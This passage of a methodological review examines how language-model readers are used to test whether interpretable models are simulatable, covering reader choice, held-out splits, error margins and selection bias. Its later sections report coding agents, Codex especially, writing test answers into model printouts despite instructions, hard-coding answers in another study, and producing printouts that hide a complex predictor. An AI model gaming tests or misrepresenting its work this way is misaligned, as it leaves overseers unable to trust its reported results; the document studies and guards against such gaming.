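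GPT-5.4 lowered some scores more than others. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, fell from 53% to 15%. That drop is far larger than chance variation, since repeated runs with the same reader had a standard deviation of less than 3 points. Two other baselines, the explainable boosting machine (an additive model) and TabPFN (a large neural network trained in advance to handle tables), fell almost to zero.

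Many of these drops come from questions that GPT-5.4 declined to answer and GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. For instance, some standard printouts only rank the inputs by importance, and no reader can calculate a prediction from a ranking. The smallest decision trees, whose printouts include every branch and leaf, scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 is stricter and therefore the better reader for this purpose, because its score depends less on luck. But it can decline only when it notices that something is missing. HingeEBM, a model from the automated search, prints a linear equation but can add a correction that the equation leaves out, and nothing in the printout indicates this.

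A correlation of 0.83 allows large changes in the scores. If a new reader halved every score, the correlation would still be perfect. With a pass mark of 50%, the gradient-boosted trees would have passed with GPT-4o as the reader and failed with GPT-5.4.

Rankings hold up better, though not completely. On the held-out tests with GPT-4o, the explainable boosting machine scored 49% and TabPFN 17%, a plausible order given that the first is an additive model and the second a large neural network. With GPT-5.4, both scored near zero, so the difference disappeared. HingeEBM, which predicts almost as accurately as TabPFN, still passed 50% of the tests and scored well above baselines with similar accuracy. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4 answered the development tests or the held-out ones in this comparison, so the size of some drops is uncertain.

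Testers can separate knowledge from luck by reporting both how often the reader answered and how often it was right, as Hong and Roth did.

The choice of reader also affects which models get built. When Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the reader during the automated search, the search favoured linear models and small trees. With GPT-4o, it had favoured additive models, many of them piecewise linear. The best new models passed up to 73% of the held-out tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression.

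### When the reader is too powerful

Suppose the subject model averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, each up to five questions deep. The full printout can have 3,200 leaves. A person might need 500 comparisons for a single prediction, but a reader that can run code can turn the printout into a program and get the exact answer immediately. It can also answer inverse questions by trying thousands of inputs. With such a reader, every fully printed model would score close to 100% regardless of its size, so the test would measure only whether the printout was complete.

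Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) introduced *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. They note that, in the extreme case, an explainer that copies the subject model's weights would allow perfect simulation with minimal comprehension. They wanted a reader that could use only explanations people can read. In practice they used GPT-4, which could not have worked through billions of copied weights in a prompt.

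Weights can be a good explanation when there are few of them. Mills and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict the outputs of an artificial model with five variables, using an error measure that is zero when the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly. The error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description in words and 0.16 with the weights. Five weights fit in a sentence, and a person could use them too. Giving a copy of the model as its explanation defeats the test only when the copy is too large for the intended audience to work through. Lipton's definition of simulatability excludes such copies by requiring that a person can do the calculation in reasonable time.

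A suite with a language model as reader needs explicit limits to get the same effect. Testers should first ban code, and Singh and colleagues' reader had only the printed text. But a language model can also work through a long calculation in writing, so testers need to limit the length of its working too. Singh and colleagues estimated that each test with GPT-4o used about 1,050 tokens (words or parts of words) for the prompt and reply together. For GPT-5.4 they assumed twice as many, because it produces more reasoning. Changing the reader can therefore also change how much calculation goes into each answer.

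The description needs a size limit too, because otherwise an explainer could fill it with the model's weights. Singh and colleagues found that the search often built such limits into its best models, for example by allowing only four leaves in a tree or printing a single equation. The right limit depends on the audience, since an auditor may have a week to read the description and a doctor only two minutes. Testers could report the reader's accuracy with descriptions of one line, one page and ten pages to show how much reading is needed for a given level of accuracy.

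Time also matters for human readers. Hase and Bansal gave every student 16 explained examples and let them read at their own pace, but they point out that a study could instead give everyone the same amount of time. Long explanations would probably do worse with a fixed time limit.

The reader can still improve within these limits. Most models failed the development test with twelve active inputs when GPT-4o was the reader. More of them would pass if the reader were a newer language model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, although their equations would be no easier for a person to follow. A better reader can also reduce uplift. When Hong and Roth's follow-up questions included extra context, GPT-4.1 predicted 63% of the answers without any explanation and GPT-3.5-turbo predicted 41%, so GPT-4.1 had less room to improve.

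Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if the same reader produced them. Testers can keep an old reader, preferably one whose weights anyone can download, since a company may withdraw a model it hosts. Whether they should also move to stronger readers depends on the audience. Singh and colleagues want models that AI agents can read, so for them a stronger agent is a more realistic reader. If the audience is human, a higher score with a newer reader is no evidence that people understand the model better, because the people have not changed.

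### Does a language model's pass carry over to people?

Singh and colleagues did not put their questions to people, and they say it is unclear how well their scores reflect human understanding. Mills and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 on their own benchmark. Ten people spent 40 hours each predicting a language model's answers, covering 1,848 prompts in all. Overall, as with GPT-4, none of the four kinds of explanation clearly beat having no explanation.

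Results on individual topics were less consistent. On questions about hiring decisions, the subject model's own rationales and lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic, so it may have had less room to improve. An automated test can therefore miss a benefit to people. It can also overstate one, as in Hong and Roth's study, where language models showed large gains and people showed almost none.

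For small tabular models, people and language models have been compared only indirectly as readers. Slack and colleagues' participants did much better with decision trees than with logistic regression. Singh and colleagues found no such gap with GPT-4o as the reader. Ordinary linear regression scored 69%, compared with 66% for the best of the standard trees and 71% for a four-leaf tree from the automated search. The tasks were different, so the comparison proves little by itself. But most people find multiplying decimals harder than following branches, so a language model's score may overstate how well people would understand models that require a lot of multiplication.

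Language models are most useful for rejecting descriptions that lack the information needed to answer the questions, since a person could not work out the answers from them either. If a model does answer correctly, the description is worth trying on people, but only a test with people can establish that they understand it.

### Ratings instead of predictions

Some researchers ask readers to rate an explanation instead of using it to make predictions. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including simplicity, clarity and faithfulness to the model. To check the ratings, they asked 48 people to rate a few of the explanations and found a rank correlation of 0.693 between the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings.

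That correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because its 32 pairs of averages cover only four explanations, each rated on eight scales. If people and GPT-5.4 both give higher marks for clarity than for help with decisions, the correlation will be positive even if they disagree about which explanation is best. On individual scales, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for help with decisions. With only four explanations, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

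Raters can also agree and still be wrong. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings with a mechanical check that removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. The correlation was −0.127, so explanations that GPT-5.4 rated as more faithful did no better on this check.

Human ratings are not much more informative. Hase and Bansal's students gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations raised accuracy on tabular data by only 0.3 points. Across the counterfactual tests, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings rose with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Outside a laboratory, people usually can't check whether an explanation is correct.

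In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly rated explanations are useful, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as the readers. The explanations were short texts about forecasts of a household's electricity use, written by a method that had scored highly for quality in an earlier study. They did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, estimating how far off each forecast was, the readers were right 39% of the time with the explanation and 42% with only the data it described. Explanations still made the readers more confident overall, and a control experiment indicated that this came from having extra text, whatever its content.

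## Dividing the suite: what to hold out and how many tests are needed

Testers have to decide which parts of a test to hold out, and so how much the held-out tests will differ from the development tests. If only the numbers in the questions change, a high held-out score shows little more than that a description works for other numbers. Testers also need enough tests that the result is unlikely to be due to luck.

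### What to hold out

Testers can hold out inputs, wordings, kinds of question, underlying functions, datasets, subject models or readers. The list runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

Suppose the description of the ridge model includes the line "the model predicts 5.97 at (2, 0, 0)". That line doesn't help answer a held-out question about a new input, (1, 3, 0), because the reader needs the coefficients to get 8.90. But using new inputs doesn't ensure that the questions test the whole model. If x₂ is zero in every development and held-out question, a printout with a badly wrong coefficient for x₂ will still pass.

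New wordings catch descriptions that depend on how a question is phrased. If a printout repeats a development question word for word beside its answer, rewording the question makes the match less obvious, but a good reader will still recognise the question and copy the answer.

Someone can also tailor a description to the kinds of question in the development set. If a printout begins "Most important input: x₀", a reader can use that line to answer one of Singh and colleagues' development tests. The held-out tests also include questions about the second most important input and the number of inputs that matter, which the reader can't answer from that line. But new kinds of question don't detect text prepared for a particular function. If tests in both sets use y = 3x₀ + 2x₁, a program could print that equation without fitting anything, and the reader could use it to answer every kind of question.

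The same program would print the wrong equation for new functions. But new functions don't catch a method that suits only the testers' style of data, such as small artificial tables with a few active inputs. Real datasets are a better check on this. HingeEBM, for example, adds its unprinted correction only when the printed equation leaves enough of the variation unexplained, so a printout that is accurate on simple data can be incomplete on messier data. Singh and colleagues held out 16 real datasets, but used them only to check how well the models predict, not how readable the printouts are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) similarly held out whole settings for language models in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*.

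New subject models matter most when testers are evaluating a tool. A tool developed on one network may score well because of that network's quirks, and testing it on a second, separately trained network can reveal this. A second network won't reveal descriptions that only one reader understands, so testers also need new readers. But a new reader alone is a poor defence against recited answers, because it can find "5.97" in the printout as easily as the old one could. Testers therefore still need the weaker checks when they use the stronger ones.

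What to hold out depends on how general the claim is. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, should be tested on unfamiliar examples of a task if they are built for that task alone, and on unfamiliar tasks if they are meant for a whole domain. Of the 17 agent benchmarks in the study, only five held out what their claims required or planned to. On one of the 17, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, the top agent scored 35.8%, more than double the best of the benchmark's original baselines. The agent's developers had written in procedures for the specific tasks, such as adding a fixed ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. Those procedures would have been useless on unfamiliar websites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly recommends holding out whole environments as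 well as tasks.

Testing a claim about one printed equation requires only new inputs and new kinds of question. Singh and colleagues make claims about methods of fitting and printing models, and testing those claims also requires new functions and new datasets. Testing a claim that a description is readable in general requires new readers too.

### A random split or a second suite?

Singh and colleagues write that they split their 200 tests at random into 43 development tests and 157 held-out tests, but the lists of tests in their appendix suggest that the split was not random. The table gives our count by family and the average number of development tests a random split would produce.

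| Family | All tests | Development tests | Average from a random split | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | 6 | 6.9 | 26 |
| Point simulation | 43 | 17 | 9.2 | 26 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | 6 | 6.9 | 26 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | 2 | 6.0 | 26 |
| Structural understanding | 28 | 2 | 6.0 | 26 |
| Complex functions | 37 | 10 | 8.0 | 27 |

Singh and colleagues probably wrote the 43 development tests first and designed the 157 held-out tests afterwards as a second suite. Fewer than one random split in 500 would put 17 or more of the point simulations in the development set, and even fewer would leave the held-out families almost exactly equal in size. The held-out tests also come mostly in groups of three variants on one theme, and a random split would have scattered some of these groups across both sets. Singh and colleagues also call the 157 tests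 "new" in several places.

A second suite can be a tougher check than a random split because it can include kinds of question that the first suite lacks. But it makes a fall in the score harder to interpret. After a random split, the two sets are equally difficult apart from chance, so a clear fall on the held-out tests suggests overfitting, meaning the models suit the development tests better than they suit similar tests in general. With a second suite, the score may also fall because the new questions are harder.

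The published pass rates show that the two sets differ in difficulty. We averaged them over all tests and found 64% for the development set and about 58% for the held-out set. Between the development and held-out sets, the pass rate fell from 90% to 62% for the feature attribution family and from 84% to 56% for structural understanding, but rose from 39% to 47% for counterfactual reasoning and from 62% to roughly 70% for complex functions. Overfitting to the development tests can't explain the increases. Pass rates differ even between tests with the same name. On Friedman-1, a standard nonlinear function, the rate fell from 63% to 22%, but on functions with a sine wave it rose from 46% to 89%.

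The different mix of families doesn't explain the overall fall either. Weighting every family equally in the development set, as the held-out set nearly does, would raise the development average from 64% to 67% and widen the gap.

Testers can estimate the difference in difficulty from models that nobody tuned on the development tests. Singh and colleagues had 16 standard models that could be used for this. Suppose the models from the search score 80% on the development tests and 65% on the held-out tests, while the standard models score 66% and 60%. About 6 of the 15 points lost would then come from harder questions, and the other 9 could come from overfitting. The estimate is rough, since harder questions may not affect both groups of models equally.

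### How precise a score is

A model's score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. For a pass rate p on n independent tests, it is

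standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. At a pass rate of 70%, the margin is 7 points on 157 tests and 14 points on 43. A model that passes 70% of the development tests could therefore have a true pass rate anywhere from about 56% to 84%.

The formula assumes that each test provides new information. If three tests are nearly identical, a model that passes one will probably pass the others, so together they provide less information than three independent tests. For groups of three, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between results in the same group. The table shows the margins at a pass rate of 70%.

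| Number of tests | Independent tests | Groups of three, r = 0.5 | Groups of three, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | ±14 points | ±19 | ±24 |
| 157 | ±7 | ±10 | ±12 |
| 323 | ±5 | ±7 | ±9 |
| 900 | ±3 | ±4 | ±5 |

The last column covers the case where tests in the same group always pass or fail together, which makes 157 tests only as informative as about 52 independent ones. Nobody has published the correlation within Singh and colleagues' groups, so the margin for their held-out scores is probably between 7 and 12 points. Miller found that grouping had larger effects in tests of language models. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

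Scores for single families of tests are much less precise. With 26 independent tests, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 18 points. The development set has just two counterfactual tests, so a model can score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Testers who want to know whether a description supports one kind of reasoning, such as working backwards from an output, need hundreds of tests of that kind.

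Comparing two models on the same tests gives a more precise result than these margins suggest. If the same questions are hard for both models, the choice of questions affects both scores similarly, and much of that effect can cancel out when we subtract one score from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference question by question. In the search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, for instance, the best new model scored 73% and ordinary linear regression 69%. The margin on the difference is 10 points if we treat the scores as unrelated, and 7 points if we assume a correlation of 0.5 between the results. Either way, a 4-point lead is too small to show that the new model is easier to simulate.

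The number of tests a suite needs therefore depends on the size of the difference the testers want to detect. If two models each pass around 70% of the tests, with the same correlation of 0.5, the testers would need about 165 independent tests for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 660 for a 5-point difference. Singh and colleagues' held-out set is about large enough to detect 10-point differences, provided its groups of three don't overlap too much.

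Asking each question several times also reduces the noise from a reader that gives different answers on different attempts, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an example with questions evenly spread from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Collecting more answers there can't cut it by more than two thirds in total. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can calculate margins for both grouped questions and paired comparisons.

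These margins don't account for poor test design. If every question in a suite concerns artificial data, adding more of them makes the score for artificial data more precise but gives no information about anything else.

### Why the best score is too high

A search makes luck matter more because it keeps the models with the highest scores. Suppose it produces 100 models that are equally easy to understand, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and scores them on 43 tests. The standard error is 7 points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high:

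70% + 2.5 × 7 points ≈ 87%

On held-out tests that played no part in the choice, the same model will on average score 70% again, so a score can fall 17 points without any cheating. Singh and colleagues did find models that recited answers, but they found them by reading the printouts. The fall in the score alone would not have proved that the models were reciting.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models answer the same questions. If the 43 questions happen to be easy, every score goes up without favoring any one model. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, selection adds about 12 points instead of 17. One hundred is a realistic number of models, since the nine main runs of Singh and colleagues' search produced between 42 and 103 working models each.

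Held-out scores become too high in the same way if anyone uses them to choose a winner. This may have happened with the ten models that Singh and colleagues collected into a software package. They describe these as top-performing models that range from the most accurate to the most interpretable, and they highlight them on a chart of predictive performance against held-out interpretability scores. They don't give an exact selection rule, but they seem to have chosen partly by held-out score.

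If so, the ten models' held-out scores, which run from 68% to 80%, are probably too high. The nine main runs produced 467 new models. As an extreme case, suppose all 467 were as easy to simulate as ordinary linear regression, which scored 69%. With independent errors, the luckiest would on average score about 80%, the same as the best of the ten. The real effect must be smaller, since the models were tested on the same questions and Singh and colleagues also cared about predictive accuracy. Still, they would need new tests to find out how much of the best model's 11-point lead over linear regression is real.

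Singh and colleagues later gave the package to AI agents that analyse data and measured its effect on BLADE, a benchmark with 13 datasets. The agents' average scores rose by between 8% and 73%. Selection on the held-out tests should not have inflated this result, because BLADE is a separate benchmark. The result is evidence that the package is useful, but it doesn't show that a reader can predict what any one of the models will do.

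### Using held-out tests more than once

Developers often look at a held-out score, change the model and test it again. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the model then depends on the held-out data, so the score is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will do on new cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 rows of 10,000 random numbers and gave each row a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They used half of the rows for training and held out the other half. They then selected columns that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out half was over 63%, because they had already used that half to choose the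 columns.

In practice, reuse often does less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly checked their scores on one held-out set. It reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned the settings of image and language models on the test data. The scores rose, but often by less than the variation from other sources, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

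These results offer little reassurance about interpretability suites, which are much smaller. CIFAR-10, one of van Gemert's image tasks, has 10,000 test images. Picking the best of 100 equally good models, each with a 70% pass rate, raises the score by about 1 point on 10,000 independent tests, compared with 17 points on 43. An AI agent that can read the questions, as a coding agent may be able to, can also take shortcuts unavailable to a competitor who sees only scores.

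The older remedy is to collect a new held-out set after each use. This is hard with medical records but easy when the data come from a formula, because testers can change the coefficients, rename the columns, generate new noise and compute a new answer key. The new questions would also add little to the reader's work. At Singh and colleagues' estimate of 1,050 tokens per question, 157 new questions for each of ten finalists would take about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 44.5 million for all the reader's answers during their searches. Putting new numbers in an old template stops a method from passing by reciting answers, but the method can still be specialised to the template, so some of the new tests should come from templates the developers have never seen.

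Testers who can't replace the questions can limit what they reveal about the results. Suppose they say only whether a model has reached a pass mark, five times in all. There are 2⁵ = 32 sequences of replies, so a developer with a fixed strategy can end up with at most 32 different models. For any one model chosen in advance, the chance that its score on 157 independent tests is at least 15 points too high is below 0.1%. For the model that the developer ends up with, the chance is therefore below 3%. This applies an argument by Dwork and colleagues about short replies. If testers give exact scores instead, each can take 158 values, so five of them allow nearly 100 billion sequences, and the argument no longer gives a useful limit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also relies on yes-or-no replies, and suggests that scientists explore one part of their data freely and use the other only to confirm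 what they find.

In Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, the developer has full access to the training data but can access the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the developer from overfitting to the held-out data. Hardt estimates that the number of permitted uses grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out cases.

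The mathematical guarantee requires far more tests than any interpretability suite has. We calculated from Dwork and colleagues' theorem that keeping the answers to 100 queries all within 10 points of the truth, with 95% probability, takes about 1.4 million held-out tests even with the smallest possible budget. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues prevented overfitting with looser settings than the theorem requires, but they had 10,000 held-out cases. The method also assumes that the two sets come from the same source. The average gap of about 6 points between Singh and colleagues' two suites would exceed the 4-point threshold from Dwork and colleagues' experiment, so many models could use up the budget without overfitting.

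*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a related algorithm for public competition leaderboards, with a version that needs no tuning. Hardt reports that it is more accurate than the reusable holdout for this purpose. He also considers having researchers commit to a full analysis plan before they see any data, but finds this too restrictive for most modern work. Such a plan may still suit the last step of a search, when the testers can name the finalists and the rule for choosing between them before they run the held-out tests.

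Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the tests behind an interface, so that the agent would submit a model and get back a score but never see the questions or expected answers. This would make reciting answers much harder. It wouldn't prevent the gradual overfitting that comes from repeated scores, so the testers would still have to limit the number of submissions. They should also return only a total score, because separate results for each test would reveal much more. The agent's code needs each test's data to fit a model, so the testers should run it somewhere it can't save the data or send it back.

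### Rewarding tools for held-out tasks

A 2025 proposal for automating interpretability research would make held-out tasks part of the reward. One AI agent would develop a tool that examines the inside of a subject model. The tool would process the model once, without information about the tasks to come. A second agent would then attempt tasks such as predicting which extra training examples would improve the subject model most, both with and without the tool's output. The first agent's reward would depend on how much the tool improved the second agent's results, rather than on raw accuracy, and on how much computation it saved. The first agent couldn't write the answers into the tool because it would never see the tasks.

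But the same tasks would score every new version of the tool. After each round, the training procedure would use the reward to adjust the first agent and keep the best version so far. This makes the tasks development tests, even though the agent never reads them. A fair final check needs separate tasks that have played no part in the reward. The proposal allows for such a set, and its author expects about 25 tasks to be enough for training, validation and testing together. That seems too few, because an equal division would leave about eight tasks for the final check. If each task is scored pass or fail, the margin of error at a 70% pass rate is about 32 points either way.

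## What happens when models are optimised against the tests

Singh and colleagues used their 43 development tests as a target for an automated search. A coding agent wrote one model after another, trying to make them both accurate and readable. Some of the models printed answers to the tests. Others printed a simple equation but made their predictions with something more complicated, which is harder to notice.

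### The search loop

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Singh and colleagues gave their agent a single Python file containing a basic model class with methods for fitting, predicting and printing. The agent edits the class, runs an accuracy evaluation and the development tests, records both scores in a table with a note on the idea, then tries another. The table serves as the agent's memory and starts with the scores of 16 standard models as baselines to beat.

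The prompt told the agent to build new models instead of tuning known ones, to keep going without asking for permission, and not to write in the test answers. If it stopped anyway, a script sent it the message "Continue." Most runs lasted 50 to 200 rounds.

The accuracy evaluation used 65 public datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 columns. Singh and colleagues ranked the models by error on each dataset, then averaged each model's ranks and divided by the number of models, so 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst.

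Six of the nine main runs used either Claude Code or Codex, with each agent run once at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The other three repeated one Claude Code setting with small changes to the prompt, and their results varied about as much as results did between agents. Together the runs produced 467 new models. Singh and colleagues estimate that three months of a $100 subscription would cover all the Claude Code experiments.

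### Accuracy and readability

Among the standard models, the more accurate ones tended to be less readable. TabPFN, the large pretrained network, had the best accuracy rank (0.16, where lower is better) but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% and the best small tree 66%, but the most readable standard models had accuracy ranks between 0.60 and 0.82.

The search found HingeEBM, which came close to TabPFN on accuracy, with a rank of 0.19, and matched linear regression on readability, passing 71% of the held-out tests. It also found TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which Codex wrote and which passed 80% of the tests with a rank of 0.36.

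The ranks don't measure how much the models' errors differ. With 483 models, 0.16 corresponds to an average place of about 77th and 0.19 to about 92nd. Many of the new models are variants of each other, so a tiny difference in error can move a model past dozens of near-copies. The accuracy gains do seem to carry over to new data. For 41 models from one run, ranks on the original datasets correlated at 0.78 with ranks on 16 held-out datasets.

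### Recited answers

Some of the new models, especially those that Codex wrote at its highest reasoning effort, scored high on the development tests but much lower on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues read these models' printouts and often found answers to the development tests, despite the instruction in the prompt.

Reciting is possible even though each test fits the model class to fresh data, because the agent can write the printing method to output anything. The method could print the same list of answers every time. It could also identify a test from its data (only one development test has 20 columns, for example). Or it could run the fitted model on the inputs in the test questions and print the results, which would be true but useless for any other input.

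Singh and colleagues argue that most of the models were sound, because development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65 across 228 models from four runs. But they calculated this after excluding the models whose held-out scores fell far below their development scores, which would usually raise the correlation. They also excluded models by score, although their inspection found recited answers only "often", so some of the excluded models may have done badly on new questions without having recited answers. It would have been fairer to read the printouts first, exclude only the models that recited answers, and report the correlation both with and without them.

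Codex also recited answers in Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, which used the same kind of loop for a different task. The agents had to write a program that uses an error-prone automatic transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. They could see their score on every recording, and the error report for each mistake included the correct verse numbers. In three runs, Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. Claude Code's programs contained none. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's, mostly because of these additions, which the instructions did not forbid.

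Askarbekuly and colleagues then changed four things at once. They held out some of the recordings, told the agents so, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project. The typed-in verse numbers disappeared. Codex's programs were better than Claude Code's at identifying and dividing the verses in the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. An agent that recites answers may therefore also be writing good general code. Singh and colleagues could check for this by deleting the recited lines from the excluded models' printouts and retesting them.

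*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests for combinations of them. Its "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three search strategies tried. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap, and in some settings they widened it. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But the gap also includes honest failures, such as features that work separately but not together, so it measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, not how often agents cheat.

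### When the printout is simpler than the predictor

HingeEBM, whose printed equation can leave out part of the prediction, works in two stages. The first is a linear model with hinge terms such as max(0, x − t), which stay at zero until x reaches t and then rise linearly. If this stage leaves enough variation unexplained, the second fits an explainable boosting machine to the remaining errors and adds its output to the prediction.

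The printout leaves out the second stage and treats each hinge in the first as if it were always active, so a term like 3·max(0, x) becomes 3x. According to Singh and colleagues, the resulting equation matches the first stage only above the highest bend. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM does not use ridge regression.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which the effect of x₂ has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. HingeEBM printed a slope of 1.54 for x₂ and an intercept of −0.12, so its equation applies roughly the slope from above zero to values below zero too. At x₂ = −2, with the other inputs at zero, the equation gives −3.19, while the true function gives −0.6. The model's actual prediction should be much closer to −0.6 because the hidden second stage captures the bend. Singh and colleagues describe the printed slope as roughly the average effect,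 but the average slope is about 0.9 if x₂ is spread evenly around zero.

Even the best possible straight line can mislead. Suppose a model predicts 3·max(0, x), where x follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one), and the printout shows the straight line that fits these predictions best. The slope of that line is the average of x times the prediction:

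slope = 3 × average of x·max(0, x) = 3 × ½ = 1.5

The intercept is the average prediction, 3 × 0.399 ≈ 1.2, so the printout is y = 1.5x + 1.2. The table compares a reader's answers with what the model does.

| Question | Answer from the printed line | Actual model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output at x = 1? | 2.7 | 3 |
| What is the output at x = 2? | 4.2 | 6 |
| What is the output at x = −2? | −1.8 | 0 |
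| How much does the output change from x = 1 to x = 2? | +1.5 | +3 |
| How much does it change from x = −2 to x = −1? | +1.5 | 0 |
| Which x gives an output of 6? | 3.2 | 2 |
| What is the lowest output between x = −2 and x = 2? | −1.8 | 0 |

The line is close enough at x = 1 to pass a test with a 10% tolerance. It would also pass a test that only checked whether x matters. But its slope is wrong everywhere, because the model's slope is always either 0 or 3. Sensitivity questions from several starting points would reveal this, as would predictions for extreme inputs, inverse questions, and questions about the lowest output or flat regions. A point prediction at x = 0 would also reveal the error, since the line gives 1.2 and the model gives 0, but one at x = 0.8 would miss it because both give 2.4.

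HingeEBM's method of flattening hinges would do even worse here. It would print 3x, which is exactly right for positive x but gives −6 at x = −2. R², a common measure of agreement, is the share of the variation in the model's output that a description reproduces. It is 0.73 for the best straight line and −0.47 for 3x, which makes 3x a worse description than giving the average output, 1.2, for every input.

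The search repeatedly produced this kind of mismatch. The table lists the ten models in Singh and colleagues' software package and the parts that each printout omits according to their descriptions.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed | What the printout omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | Bends, and an additive model that corrects errors |
| DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | 0.25 | 71% | Unclear; a linear model trained to imitate large sets of trees |
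| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 71% | A blend of many trees and a linear model |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | A random forest that corrects errors |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Gradient-boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 76% | Nothing beyond light rounding |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 78% | Slight curves, shown as straight lines |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 0.58 | 73% | Nothing mentioned |
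| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | Nothing mentioned |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 73% | Slight curves, shown as straight lines |

The four models that clearly predict with a large component that their printouts leave out are all among the five most accurate. Much of the apparent improvement on the trade-off between accuracy and readability therefore comes from combining a complicated predictor with a simple printout. HingeEBM scores about the same as linear regression on the reading tests because the reader sees a linear equation, but it predicts well because of parts missing from the printout. SparseSignedBasisPursuit is better evidence that the search found something new, because it beats linear regression on both accuracy and readability without a hidden predictor. However, its lead in readability is smaller than the margin of error for a single score.

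Singh and colleagues' tests penalise mismatches between a model's printout and its predictions to some extent, because the correct answers come from the fitted model or the function behind the data, not from the printout. But the researchers measured accuracy on the 65 public datasets and readability on small artificial ones, where HingeEBM's second stage can stay switched off. Its accuracy rank of 0.19 and readability score of 71% therefore come from different fitted models, and neither measures how well its printouts match its predictions on the public datasets.

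Two of the models may also give different answers to the same question, depending on whether they make one prediction at a time or many. Singh and colleagues describe TeacherStudentRuleSpline as using boosted trees for its "batch path", and DualPathSparseSymbolic as having a "single-row" equation for display. If these models use the simple equation for single predictions, it will perfectly match the correct answers in a test that takes them from single predictions. The accuracy evaluation uses many predictions made at once, so it would measure the complicated predictor instead. The published descriptions don't make clear whether this happens.

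### Fair summary or false transparency?

A description much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this by measuring a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a simpler description matched the model on every input, it would give a program for the model shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. So a mismatch alone doesn't make a description deceptive.

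The size and location of the errors matter, and so does the reader's purpose. Rao distinguishes average error from worst-case error. For y = 1.5x + 1.2, the typical error is 0.9, but the error grows without limit as x moves away from zero. The line may be good enough for someone who wants to know which inputs matter overall, but it would be dangerous for a doctor whose patient has x = −2. Rao also shows that descriptions can be simpler when they only need to cover part of the input space. In this example, the exact description, "3x when x is above zero, otherwise 0", is almost as simple as the straight line.

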